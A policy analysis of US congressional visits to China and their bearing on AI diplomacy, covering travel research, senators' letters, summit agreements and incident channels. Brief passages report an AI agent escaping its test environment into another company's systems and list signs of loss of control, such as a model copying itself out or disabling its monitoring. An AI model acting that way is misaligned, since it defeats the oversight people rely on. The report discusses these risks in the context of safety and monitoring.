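The commission had promised to include relevant findings from the trip in its annual report, which it released on November 18. The report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, and emphasizes AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia. One chapter covers China's use of data and another its bid to control the AI "stack", from chips to finished models. The overview in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) does not mention the trip. The commission might well have written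 both chapters without traveling, since it had already covered data in August and regularly studies Chinese technology.

The trip did not soften the commission's public position. Alhurra reported that at the report's launch, Schriver accused China of supporting Iran's military and economy during that year's war and of evading sanctions to help Iran and Russia. Trump was meeting Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen the same day. Those who went on the trip may still have learned something, since what travelers learn can also make them more worried.

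The commission plans to visit every year, but can do so only if China keeps letting it in. The commission's latest recommendations on AI and chips may also give executives a new reason to stay away. If the commission publishes which companies it asks to meet next time and when each replies, it will be easier to tell why they stay away.

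## Whether travel changes what members of Congress do

Members of Congress who travel abroad together seem to cooperate slightly more across party lines on legislation afterward. Political scientists found this by comparing travel records with bills, though part of the difference probably comes from the kind of member who chooses to go. Their studies did not measure whether a trip changes a member's opinion of the country visited. The nine members who went to China in September 2025 and May 2026 have since taken quite different positions on AI. The trip does not seem to have changed the views of those whose earlier positions are known.

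### Who travels, and with whom

Members who travel differ from other members before they leave, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot show the effect of a trip. McGee and Theriault (2022), in *Partisanship in Congressional Travels abroad*, measured some of these differences using every publicly funded foreign trip by House members from 1977 to 2018. They counted "country-days", so a trip to China from June 21 to 24 counts as four, and separated the days members spent alone, only with their own party, or with both parties.

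Many members never travel, some because they refuse on principle and others because nobody invites them. The statistical model therefore estimates how likely a member is to rule out travel and how many days the others spend abroad. Members travel more if they have safe seats, have served for a long time, or sit on a foreign-policy or other powerful committee. Ideology has no clear effect on how much members travel, but it does affect whom they travel with.

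| Members | Traveling with | Country-days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ideologically extreme Democrats | Own party only | About 5 | 2 for the average Democrat |
| Most ideologically extreme Republicans | Own party only | About 4 | Just under 2 for the average Republican |
| Most moderate Democrats | Both parties | Almost 11 | About 5 for the most extreme Democrats |
| Blue Dog Coalition (moderate Democrats) | Both parties | About 16 | About 8 for other Democrats |
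| Tea Party Caucus (conservative Republicans) | Both parties | About 7 | About 9 for other Republicans |

*Leaving on a Jet Plane* (Alduncin, Parker and Theriault, 2017), an earlier study of House travel from 1977 to 2012, found the biggest change among Republicans. As Congress polarized, very conservative Republicans became much more likely to travel only with their own party. Moderate Republicans still joined bipartisan delegations but also took more Republican-only trips. Unlike McGee and Theriault, Alduncin and colleagues found that ideologically extreme members were less likely to travel at all. The two studies cover different years, which may explain the disagreement.

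Neither study shows what members did after they came home, and both leave out the Senate. But they help explain who went to China. All four members of Adam Smith's House delegation sat on the Armed Services or Foreign Affairs committees, whose members travel more than most. A member who agrees to spend a week in Beijing with colleagues from the other party is probably already interested in foreign policy and fairly comfortable with those colleagues. If that member later supports talks with China, the trip may have had little influence on that position.

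### Travel and cooperation on bills

*Interpersonal Relationships and Legislative Collaboration in Congress* (Curry and Roberts, 2023) is the most direct study of what happens after trips. Curry and Roberts recorded who traveled with whom on codels from 1994 to 2020 and interviewed 21 senior congressional staff. To measure cooperation, they looked at original cosponsors, the members whose names are on a bill when its sponsor introduces it. Any member can easily add a name later, but staff told the researchers that original cosponsors usually help develop the bill.

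Pairs of members who had traveled together were more likely to work on bills together, but the effect is small for any one member. According to *Trust on the tarmac* (2025), a Roll Call column on the research, a frequent traveler might have an original cosponsor from the other party about 5 percent more often than a colleague who stays home. If the colleague finds such a cosponsor for 40 of every 100 bills, the traveler would find one for 42 if the 5 percent is a relative difference, or 45 if it is in percentage points.

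Some of the link between traveling together and writing bills together may not be an effect of travel. A Republican who likes working with Democrats is more likely both to join a mixed delegation and to write bills with Democrats. Curry and Roberts acknowledge this problem and say their methods only partly address it. The column's examples include Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Joni Ernst, who traveled to Afghanistan together in 2019 and later won changes to how the military prosecutes sexual assault, but they had taken up that cause together before the trip.

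Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Murphy, who helped to reach a gun-control agreement in 2022, had not known each other before an overseas trip. Tillis said the long days of travel had built the trust behind the deal. *Interpersonal Relationships, Bipartisanship, and January 6th* (Curry and Roberts, 2024) describes this case but is mainly about what happens when relationships break down. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, many Democrats said they could no longer work with the 139 House Republicans who had voted against certifying the presidential election results.

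The researchers compared each member's record before and after the attack, allowing for changes that affected the whole House. Lasting traits, such as a cooperative temperament, therefore cannot explain any change they found. The share of the objectors' bills and resolutions with a Democratic original cosponsor fell by 15 percentage points more than other trends would predict, or by about 7 points for bills alone. To check whether the objectors had simply begun writing bills that Democrats disliked, the researchers also examined bills that the same member introduced in identical form before and after the attack.

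This is good evidence that personal relationships affect lawmaking. It does not establish that a trip creates relationships strong enough to do so, because five days of meetings are a much smaller shock than a riot followed by a public quarrel.

Private trips may also help members by teaching them about policy. McGee and Moniz (2022), in *Gift Travel in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied privately sponsored trips from 2007 to 2019 and interviewed former members, staff and sponsors. They found that travelers valued the specific policy information they gained, and that members who took more of these trips were more effective legislators, especially if they were Democrats. But sponsors want influence, so they have good reason to invite members who already get bills passed.

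The evidence that trips change opinions is mostly anecdotal. JTA's *For AIPAC, congressional trips are effective way to boost Israel* credits a 1985 visit with changing the perspective of Senator Jesse Helms, who consistently supported Israel afterward. Helms had also just survived a close election, which might have given him other reasons to change. A former legislative director of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, could not think of anyone who had returned with a less favorable view. But a lobby that chooses the guests and plans the program is more likely to win members over than an official delegation that goes to Beijing partly to complain.

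### What the nine travelers did afterward

The table gives each member's best-known later activity on AI or technology competition with China.

| Member | Trip | Later activity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith (D) | September 2025 | Argued that guarding US research would not preserve the US lead |
| Chrissy Houlahan (D) | September 2025 | None known |
| Ro Khanna (D) | September 2025 | Took up US-China AI risks in hearings |
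| Michael Baumgartner (R) | September 2025 | Called for more contact between officers, without singling out AI |
| Steve Daines (R) | May 2026 | Urged the US to win the AI race and opposed regulation |
| Maria Cantwell (D) | May 2026 | Signed a letter seeking an AI agreement with China |
| Deb Fischer (R) | May 2026 | None known |
| Mike Lee (R) | May 2026 | None known |
| Jerry Moran (R) | May 2026 | None known |

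A member whose entry is "None known" may still have acted. Members question witnesses, write to agencies and negotiate the wording of bills, and journalists report little of this.

Of the nine, Khanna has done the most on the subject. Democrats on the House select committee on China announced his September 2026 hearing on a binding AI agreement, but no known account describes the testimony or confirms that the hearing took place. Any hearing was probably unofficial, because the Republican majority controlled the committee's official hearings.

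In early December Khanna spoke at what IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) calls a "shadow hearing" on AI and cyber risks between the two countries. Members of the minority party hold shadow hearings to publicize an issue when they cannot schedule an official hearing. They can invite witnesses but cannot compel testimony, and the hearings do not lead to committee votes. Khanna called on Congress to regulate and tax AI to protect jobs, a mostly domestic demand.

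His trip to China may have made him more interested in an agreement. But he represents part of Silicon Valley and sits on the select committee, so he had good reason to work on AI and China even without the trip. AI also changed a great deal in the year between the trip and the September announcement.

Members who have traveled to China still disagree about policy, so if travel affects their views on AI, it does not move them all in the same direction. Chuck Schumer, who led the 2023 delegation, demanded at a news conference on September 23, 2026, that President Trump "draw a hard line" on advanced chips. He had also joined Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, in introducing a bill to stop chipmaking equipment from reaching China through allied countries, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Daines wants American companies to compete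 inside China, while Cantwell wants the two governments to agree on rules.

### The letter from 17 senators

The letter Cantwell signed is the clearest action on AI diplomacy by any of the five senators who went to China in May 2026. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led it, and 16 colleagues signed it the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted a formal agreement on testing and using advanced models. They also wanted Trump to consider a mutual pause in development as part of an effort to prevent the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

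The senators wanted technical ways to check compliance, and compared the task with US-Soviet nuclear arms agreements. They considered safeguards in both countries insufficient, noting that US testing before release was voluntary and that they did not know how consistently China applied its rules. They also said talks with Beijing should not delay stronger US safeguards.

All 17 signers were Democrats. IANS names five of them: Van Hollen, Cantwell, Ben Ray Luján, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. Of those five, only Cantwell had gone to China in 2023 or 2026. The only other Democratic senators who had made one of those trips were Schumer, Maggie Hassan and Jon Ossoff, so between one and four of the signers had gone. Schumer probably did not sign, since IANS treats his demand on chips as a separate appeal.

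The table divides the Senate by party and travel, counting the two independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Group | Senators | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who traveled in 2023 or 2026 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Other Democrats | 43 | 13 to 16 |
| Republicans who traveled in 2023 or 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| Other Republicans | 46 | 0 |

Party explains most of this pattern. About 36 percent of Democrats signed, but no Republicans did, including the seven who had traveled, four of them on Cantwell's own trip. The comparison among Democrats depends on how many of the four Democratic travelers signed. If only Cantwell did, the rate was 25 percent for travelers and 37 percent for other Democrats. If all four did, the rates were 100 and 30 percent.

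Cantwell's signature alone is weak evidence that travel had an effect. If someone had picked the 17 signers at random from the 47 Democrats, at least one of the four travelers would have been among them about 85 percent of the time. All four would have been among them only about once in 75 draws, so signatures from all four would be harder to attribute to chance. But they could still mean that Democrats who favor dialogue with China are more willing to go there.

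The lack of Republican signatures does not prove that the Republican travelers oppose an agreement. Van Hollen may have asked only Democrats to sign, and Republicans rarely join a Democratic letter pressing a Republican president. Daines, for example, had said in May that he expected the summit to produce some kind of dialogue on AI. *Partisanship, Military Constituencies, and District Competitiveness* (2025), a study of why some members joined letters criticizing the International Criminal Court, also treats party as a main factor. But members of both parties signed those letters, so party does not always determine who signs.

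Cantwell's earlier record is another reason for doubt, because she was concerned about AI safety well before her trip. She led a bill that created a national advisory committee on AI and, as chair of the Commerce Committee in 2024, advanced a bipartisan package of AI bills. In 2025, according to her Senate Commerce Committee release, she stopped an attempt to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. Her support for an agreement with China might be newer, and the trip could have contributed to it, but she has not publicly said that it did.

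The letter itself gives more immediate reasons, including recent safety incidents involving AI models and news that Trump planned to discuss AI with Xi. Those reasons applied equally to senators who had never been to China. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

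### Members who were active without a recent trip

House Democrats had sent a similar appeal on September 18, five days before the senators. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the effort, joined by 26 others. They asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to set shared safety standards and "red lines" with China, open a permanent crisis channel and help researchers in the two countries talk to each other. They also asked for the two governments to address the spread of advanced AI to third parties. These proposals were more detailed than anything Smith's delegation is known to have said in Beijing about AI.

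None of the letter's three leaders had been on any of the five known trips since 2023. Their committee jobs better explain their involvement. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Bera and Jacobs are the senior Democrats on its East Asia and Africa subcommittees, respectively. The letter also cites researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who had warned the week before that AI without guardrails could endanger humanity.

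The three House Democrats who went to China in 2025, Smith, Houlahan and Khanna, are not on the list of signers published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. This does not show that travel made them less interested in dialogue. Only about one in seven House Democrats signed, so three chosen at random would all be missing from the list nearly two-thirds of the time. Khanna's work on an agreement that same month also shows that a member can support the idea without signing this letter.

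Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia did not sign either and was not on any of the recent trips, but in November he called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). His argument depends on a shared danger, which members can learn about from briefings and news reports without visiting China.

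Older trips complicate the comparison. Dina Titus, who signed the House letter, led a delegation to China in 2019. McCallum and Featherston found that 32 percent of members of Congress had visited China or Taiwan. At that rate, five or six of the 17 senators and about nine of the 29 House signers would have made such a visit even if travel had no effect on their decision to sign, so a few old visits among them would be weak evidence of an effect.

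Members without a recent trip have also led much of the work on chip controls. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, whom China has sanctioned, introduced a bill to require location tracking in advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. Baumgartner, Meeks, Bera and Jacobs all belong to that committee, but because the vote was unanimous, it cannot be used to compare members who traveled with those who did not.

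Agreement between the parties on such bills is common enough that travel is not needed to explain it. James Bryan and Jordan Tama examined nearly 3,000 important congressional votes since the end of the Cold War. They found less division on international issues than on domestic ones, and more agreement on security than on international economics, according to *Polarization and US foreign policy*, an overview of research in the field. Votes in which more than 90 percent of one party opposed more than 90 percent of the other were the exception in foreign policy.

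### What would show an effect

To tell whether a trip changed members' views, researchers would need to know what members thought before they left. They could ask each traveler, shortly before departure and again six months later, questions such as whether the United States should tell China about serious AI accidents and whether the two countries should test advanced models by common rules. A member who answered yes both times would not count as having changed their mind, even if they gave an enthusiastic speech on returning.

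They would also need a comparison group, because events can change members' views whether or not they travel, as the AI incidents of 2026 may have done. The best group would be members who wanted to go but could not for reasons unrelated to their views. An example would be a senator who agreed to the original March dates of Daines's 2026 trip but could not make the new ones in May, if there was one.

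The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will offer another test, because bills that have not passed will expire and members often reintroduce them unchanged. Researchers could check whether Moran or Fischer becomes an original cosponsor of a Cantwell bill they had not supported before. Since the wording would be the same, a new cosponsor would be more likely to reflect a changed relationship. Curry and Roberts made this kind of comparison with identical bills from before and after January 2021.

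Dobson and Lollis (2026) have published scores for how often each member of Congress worked with the other party in each of 34 policy areas from 1983 to 2024, based on more than 2.4 million decisions to cosponsor bills. The scores provide a pre-trip baseline for eight of the nine recent travelers, but not for Baumgartner, who entered Congress in 2025. They are less useful for the 2023 trip, because each score covers a two-year term of Congress and the senators traveled in the middle of one.

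With only nine travelers, even good records could not show a small average effect. If members' rates of cooperation with the other party typically moved up or down by 20 percentage points between terms for unrelated reasons, the average for nine travelers would vary by about 7 points by chance, more than the 5 percent difference in the research on codels. The two trips also created only seven pairs from opposite parties: Baumgartner with each of three Democrats, and Cantwell with each of four Republicans.

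For now, one well-documented change of mind would be more informative than an average. If Lee, Fischer or Moran had opposed common testing rules before the trip, then supported them afterward and said which conversation in China had persuaded them, that would be much stronger evidence that travel changes what members do than another Democratic signature on a letter.

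## Government talks and unofficial dialogues compared with congressional visits

The clearest US-Chinese agreements on AI have come from the two governments. In September 2026 they agreed in writing to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. No congressional visit is known to have produced anything similar. Researchers who meet unofficially have discussed the technical risks in more detail than members of Congress have, but they cannot make commitments for either government. At their May 2026 summit, the two countries' leaders agreed to hold AI talks. Five senators had visited China a week earlier, but AI was on the summit's agenda before they left.

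### The talks of 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technology agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article, infers that Washington mainly wanted to manage AI risks while Beijing mainly wanted to steady relations. The two sides published separate readouts and no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US chip controls.

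Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima that November, affirming "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers the decision to launch, but not the AI systems that might sort radar data or recommend a target beforehand, and it includes no way to check compliance.

Both results came in a year when no member of Congress visited China. The Geneva talks grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Chuck Schumer's delegation had met Xi a month earlier, but AI is not known to have come up on that trip, so governments can evidently start talking about AI without help from legislators.

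Government talks can also stop, and more than two years passed before the next round. After Trump returned to office, bargaining over AI was mostly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs.

### What the Beijing summit settled

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026, but the White House's written summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated May 17, does not mention it. The summary covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Iran, North Korea and two new boards for trade and investment. The formal announcement came only from China, where foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said two days later that the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

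American officials discussed the plan only in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, May 14, 2026). Bessent used "guardrails" to mean steps to stop criminals or terrorists from getting the models. These steps would not limit what American or Chinese companies build, and they have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

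Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails" but that agreeing on them was "a little hard" while the two countries were competing. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

### The agreement of September 2026

The talks took four months to arrange. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and called their discussion of trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). On September 24, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. It was the first of Trump's presidency; the Geneva talks took place under Biden.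 The two reports may describe the same meeting.

After the summit, each government published a list of results, and the passages on AI nearly match. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Both versions include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

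Matching texts from the two governments are much better evidence of an agreement than an interview, because each government can be held to its own words. But the governments agreed only to talk and to warn each other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report.

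The Chinese list also commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Adam Smith's House delegation had asked for better military communication a year earlier, but no public source connects that request to the memorandum, and the list does not mention AI in that context. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Chinese statement gives few details.

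### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the nonprofit that used to organize regular congressional trips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This Chinese readout presents the point as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the leaders. It does not mention model testing, the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

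The next day Bessent announced a more specific result on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

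Under the first of these, a person would have to take part each time a drone chose a target, whereas under the third, a person could approve an attack and then leave the drones to choose every target. Bessent did not define "major". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), and neither is known to have written it down.

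Some coverage made the result sound firmer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does not explain what those guardrails are, and the Chinese readout does not contain the phrase.

| Summit in 2026 | Both sides wrote | One side wrote | One side only said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing known on AI | China: the governments will hold an AI dialogue | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state groups |
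| Washington, September | AI dialogue, another exchange by November, incident channel | US: both will use the term "super intelligence" | US: Trump is reluctant to add guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November | Nothing known on AI | China: Xi wants AI kept under human control | US: humans must take part in military decisions |

### Whether the incident channel works yet

As of early December 2026, neither government is known to have announced that the incident channel is open, tested it or sent an alert through it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

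Those gaps matter because, besides a phone number, a warning system needs an office on each side that can recognize an incident quickly. This usually means that an AI company has to tell its government first. The two governments also need a shared threshold for sending warnings, or one will expect warnings that the other sees no reason to send. The office that receives a warning has to know whether to ask questions, warn its own companies or offer help.

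A recent case shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting incidents. During testing in 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers around the world share AI models. An article from Tsinghua University cites the incident as a reason for sustained communication. Washington would have had to alert Beijing under a rule covering any model that leaves its test environment, but perhaps not under one covering only harm inside the other country.

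Each government also has a reason not to send an alert, since doing so would reveal a security failure and something about what its best models can do. The article criticizes China for not publishing a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. Members of Congress who visit China could ask officials there which incidents they would report, and the answers would be useful to the American officials designing the channel.

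### Three researchers in Shanghai and Beijing

About two weeks before the May summit, three Americans went to China to discuss loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, and used to work for the FBI and the National Security Council. Mark Beall heads the AI Policy Network and was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI center. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and once worked at OpenAI. They arrived in Shanghai on April 22 and left Beijing six days later.

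In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe speaking at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. Beall used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, while Elmgren explained how developers might control systems too complex for people to supervise alone. His methods included several layers of monitoring, research into what happens inside a model, and using some AI systems to oversee others.

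Kelly presented a method called indications and warning, which he and his colleagues had adapted from intelligence work. Analysts list in advance the signs that would probably appear before a crisis, then watch for them. Before an invasion, for example, an army might move fuel and field hospitals toward the border. For loss of control, the signs might include a model trying to copy itself to an outside server or switch off its monitoring. A single sign might mean little, but several together could justify an alarm. The incident channel lacks a public threshold, and a list like this could supply one. Neither government is known to have adopted Kelly's method.

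The three also held private discussions with researchers, officials and people from industry, which they considered among the most substantive of the trip. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries. But they published no joint text and did not name the officials or report what they said. They had gone to China to promote cooperation on this risk, so their encouraging conclusion needs independent support.

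Even so, their account contains more about AI risk than everything on record from the five congressional trips combined.

### A longer-running dialogue among scientists

Unofficial dialogues can leave a clearer record when participants meet repeatedly and sign what they agree on. Leading computer scientists from China and Western countries have done this since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

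In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement proposing "red lines" for AI: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, the group urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents.

The two governments agreed on an incident channel two years later. This is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them, because many other people had proposed incident reporting and hotlines by then. The documented results are the statements, which bind no government or company. But they show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on specific dangers. Neither the summits nor the congressional visits have shown such agreement among political leaders. The series also includes participants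 from other countries, so its agreements do not show what Americans and Chinese could settle between themselves.

### How the channels compare

| | Government talks | Unofficial dialogue | Congressional visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to commit | Yes, for the executive branch | None | None abroad, but a vote on laws at home |
| Technical depth | Unclear, since diplomats and trade officials have led | High when specialists attend | Low on the public record |
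| Confidentiality | High, though leaders give interviews | High in private sessions | Mixed |
| Continuity | 28 months between the first two rounds | Depends on funding and permission to travel | Five trips in three years |
| Access to leaders | Presidents and ministers | Usually officials below the top | President, premier and ministers |

Government officials can commit their countries, but much of what they arrange may not survive an election. Members of Congress cannot commit the United States, though they could later fund an incident office or write its duties into law. No member is known to have offered to do this as a next step in talks with Chinese officials.

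*Technical depth.* Government talks are not necessarily technical. Diplomats led for China in Geneva, and the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating most AI matters by the time of the Beijing summit, according to a Fudan University article that cites Reuters. The negotiators were a convenient channel because they already met often. The article predicted that they would steer the talks toward trade and export controls. If that is right, specialists outside government will have to do much of the detailed work on risk.

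An engineer is more likely to admit in confidential talks that a safety test failed, because the admission will not appear in a news story or a report to Congress. Members of Congress can hold private conversations too, but they answer to voters and usually want to publicize what they did. Some knowledge is too valuable to share even in a private dialogue. Semafor, citing The New York Times, noted that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

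Trump's return to office interrupted the government talks that Biden had begun. Members of Congress often serve under several presidents and could preserve contacts through such a change, but they travel to China too rarely to do so. Scientists can keep meeting when administrations change, though either government can make that harder by denying visas or discouraging attendance.

*Access to leaders.* Congressional visits provide the best access. Xi or Premier Li Qiang received the delegations of 2023, 2025 and May 2026, while Kelly, Beall and Elmgren did not report meeting anyone of that rank. But this access is useful for AI only if the visitors raise the subject.

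A delegation could combine some of these strengths by bringing a specialist or meeting researchers before it leaves. A senator with ten minutes to spare in a meeting with the premier could then ask one precise question, such as whether China would report it if a model escaped from a test.

### Whether the senators prepared the ground for AI talks

The idea that Steve Daines's May 2026 delegation prepared the ground for AI talks comes partly from combining two news reports. While Kelly, Beall and Elmgren were in China, the South China Morning Post reported that Daines would lead senators to Shanghai and Beijing, a trip the three say was meant to help "lay the groundwork". A Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent separately confirmed that AI would be on the summit's agenda. The three saw the two reports together as a sign that engaging China on AI served American interests. Neither report,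 as they describe it, shows that the senators were preparing the AI part of the summit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11 | Daines plans a May trip to study Chinese innovation |
| April 24 | South China Morning Post reports on the senators' trip |
| By April 28 | Wall Street Journal confirms AI is on the summit agenda |
| May 7 | Senators meet Li Qiang, Wang Yi and Zhao Leji |
| May 13 | Daines predicts a framework or dialogue on AI |
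| May 14 | Bessent says the two sides will set up a protocol |
| May 19 | China announces that the governments will hold AI talks |

AI was on the agenda at least nine days before the senators' meetings in Beijing, so those meetings cannot have put it there. Daines could have suggested the subject to Trump before the trip, but then the credit would belong to their friendship rather than to the visit.

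The dates cannot show whether the senators influenced what the leaders decided about AI once it was on the agenda. A week is long enough for a senator to tell Li that Congress would welcome regular talks, and for Li to pass that on to Xi, but that doesn't mean it happened. Other diplomatic work that month may also have shaped the summit.

Daines correctly predicted a dialogue, but Bessent publicly described a similar plan the next day. The prediction shows that Daines was well informed or guessed well, not that he proposed the dialogue.

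The published accounts of the senators' meetings do not mention AI or a meeting with He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks through which the governments were coordinating most AI matters. This makes a detailed contribution from the senators less likely but does not rule it out, because Li outranks He and could have passed a message to him.

The timing of the AI talks also has a simpler explanation. In May, Bessent told CNBC that Anthropic's Mythos had brought a sudden jump in capability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He wanted to keep non-state groups from getting such models. This concern gave Washington a reason to talk to Beijing whether or not any senators visited.

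The case that the senators influenced China is stronger on trade than on AI. Ten days after their meetings, the White House announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm products a year. China also renewed the expired listings of more than 400 American beef facilities, which Daines had been requesting since March 2025. American negotiators wanted the same things, and Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was on the list of business leaders traveling with Trump. Still, the senators are known to have asked for what China then gave on trade, while no such request is known for the AI dialogue.

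Daines's next trip to China cannot have started the September AI talks either, because he did not return until August 26. Reuters had reported by July 21 that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Daines might still have affected the content of the talks, but only a participant's account or a document from them could show this.

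## The arguments for and against the visits

Most people who have published an opinion on congressional visits to China want more of them. Critics have mainly attacked broader targets, such as diplomacy with Beijing in general or the exchange programs that China used to pay for. So supporters have often been the ones to state the objections to the visits, before answering them. AI is a small part of this debate.

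Whether the two governments should discuss AI at all is a separate and more divisive question. A senator may want colleagues to tour Chinese factories to learn how to compete, and still think talks on AI safety would be naive.

### The case for going

McCallum and Featherston call visits to China an "irreplaceable" source of first-hand knowledge that written analyses and videos cannot provide. Their colleague Scott Kennedy explained for CSIS in 2023 how members might learn something even from officials who mostly recite talking points. A visitor can ask two ministries why a regulation exists, and if their answers differ, the government may be divided on the subject. A visitor who returns a year later can also see whether the answers have changed.

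The evidence for this argument is mostly testimony, and the best of it comes from trips to other places. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and Congress* (2026), the transcript of a January event, Senator Chris Coons describes a day in a patrol plane over the South China Sea with Senator Pete Ricketts. They watched Chinese ships crowd around disputed reefs, and Coons said he "could not possibly have understood this without seeing it". He also left one visit despondent about Taiwan's defenses and a later one more hopeful, after briefings more detailed than any he had received before. Taiwan wants American senators to understand its defenses, but Beijing has much less reason to explain its army or its AI laboratories to them.

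Members can also learn without traveling. Coons and Ricketts got the idea for a bill on Taiwan's energy supplies from a war game they organized for colleagues, in which China tried to cut off the island's fuel. Members could rehearse an AI emergency the same way.

Qian and Thomas argue that unfamiliarity with China leads to bad policy. Their example is President Trump, who raised tariffs in 2025 expecting China to give in and later retreated. But they also note that Trump had visited China in 2017, so the example shows at most that one old visit does not prevent a mistake. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, written after a trip to study Chinese technology, also warns that many of Washington's assumptions are out of date, a view the travelers held before they left.

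Nobody has really tested this argument on AI, and Kennedy does not mention AI in listing twelve benefits of travel. A visitor can see delivery robots in the subway, as The Diplomat points out, but a chatbot looks much the same in Hangzhou as in Montana. Visitors would learn more about Chinese AI from conversations about, for example, who decides whether a model is safe to release and what happens when a regulator disagrees with the company.

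Adam Smith argues for keeping in touch while the governments are at odds. He told CSIS in November 2025 that Washington had plenty of ideas for beating China but needed "a plan for coexisting with China". Neither country is going away, he said, so they have to start by talking. Michael Baumgartner, the only Republican on Smith's trip, wrote for Fox News that dialogue is "insurance against miscalculation" and hoped that future delegations would be "large and frequent".

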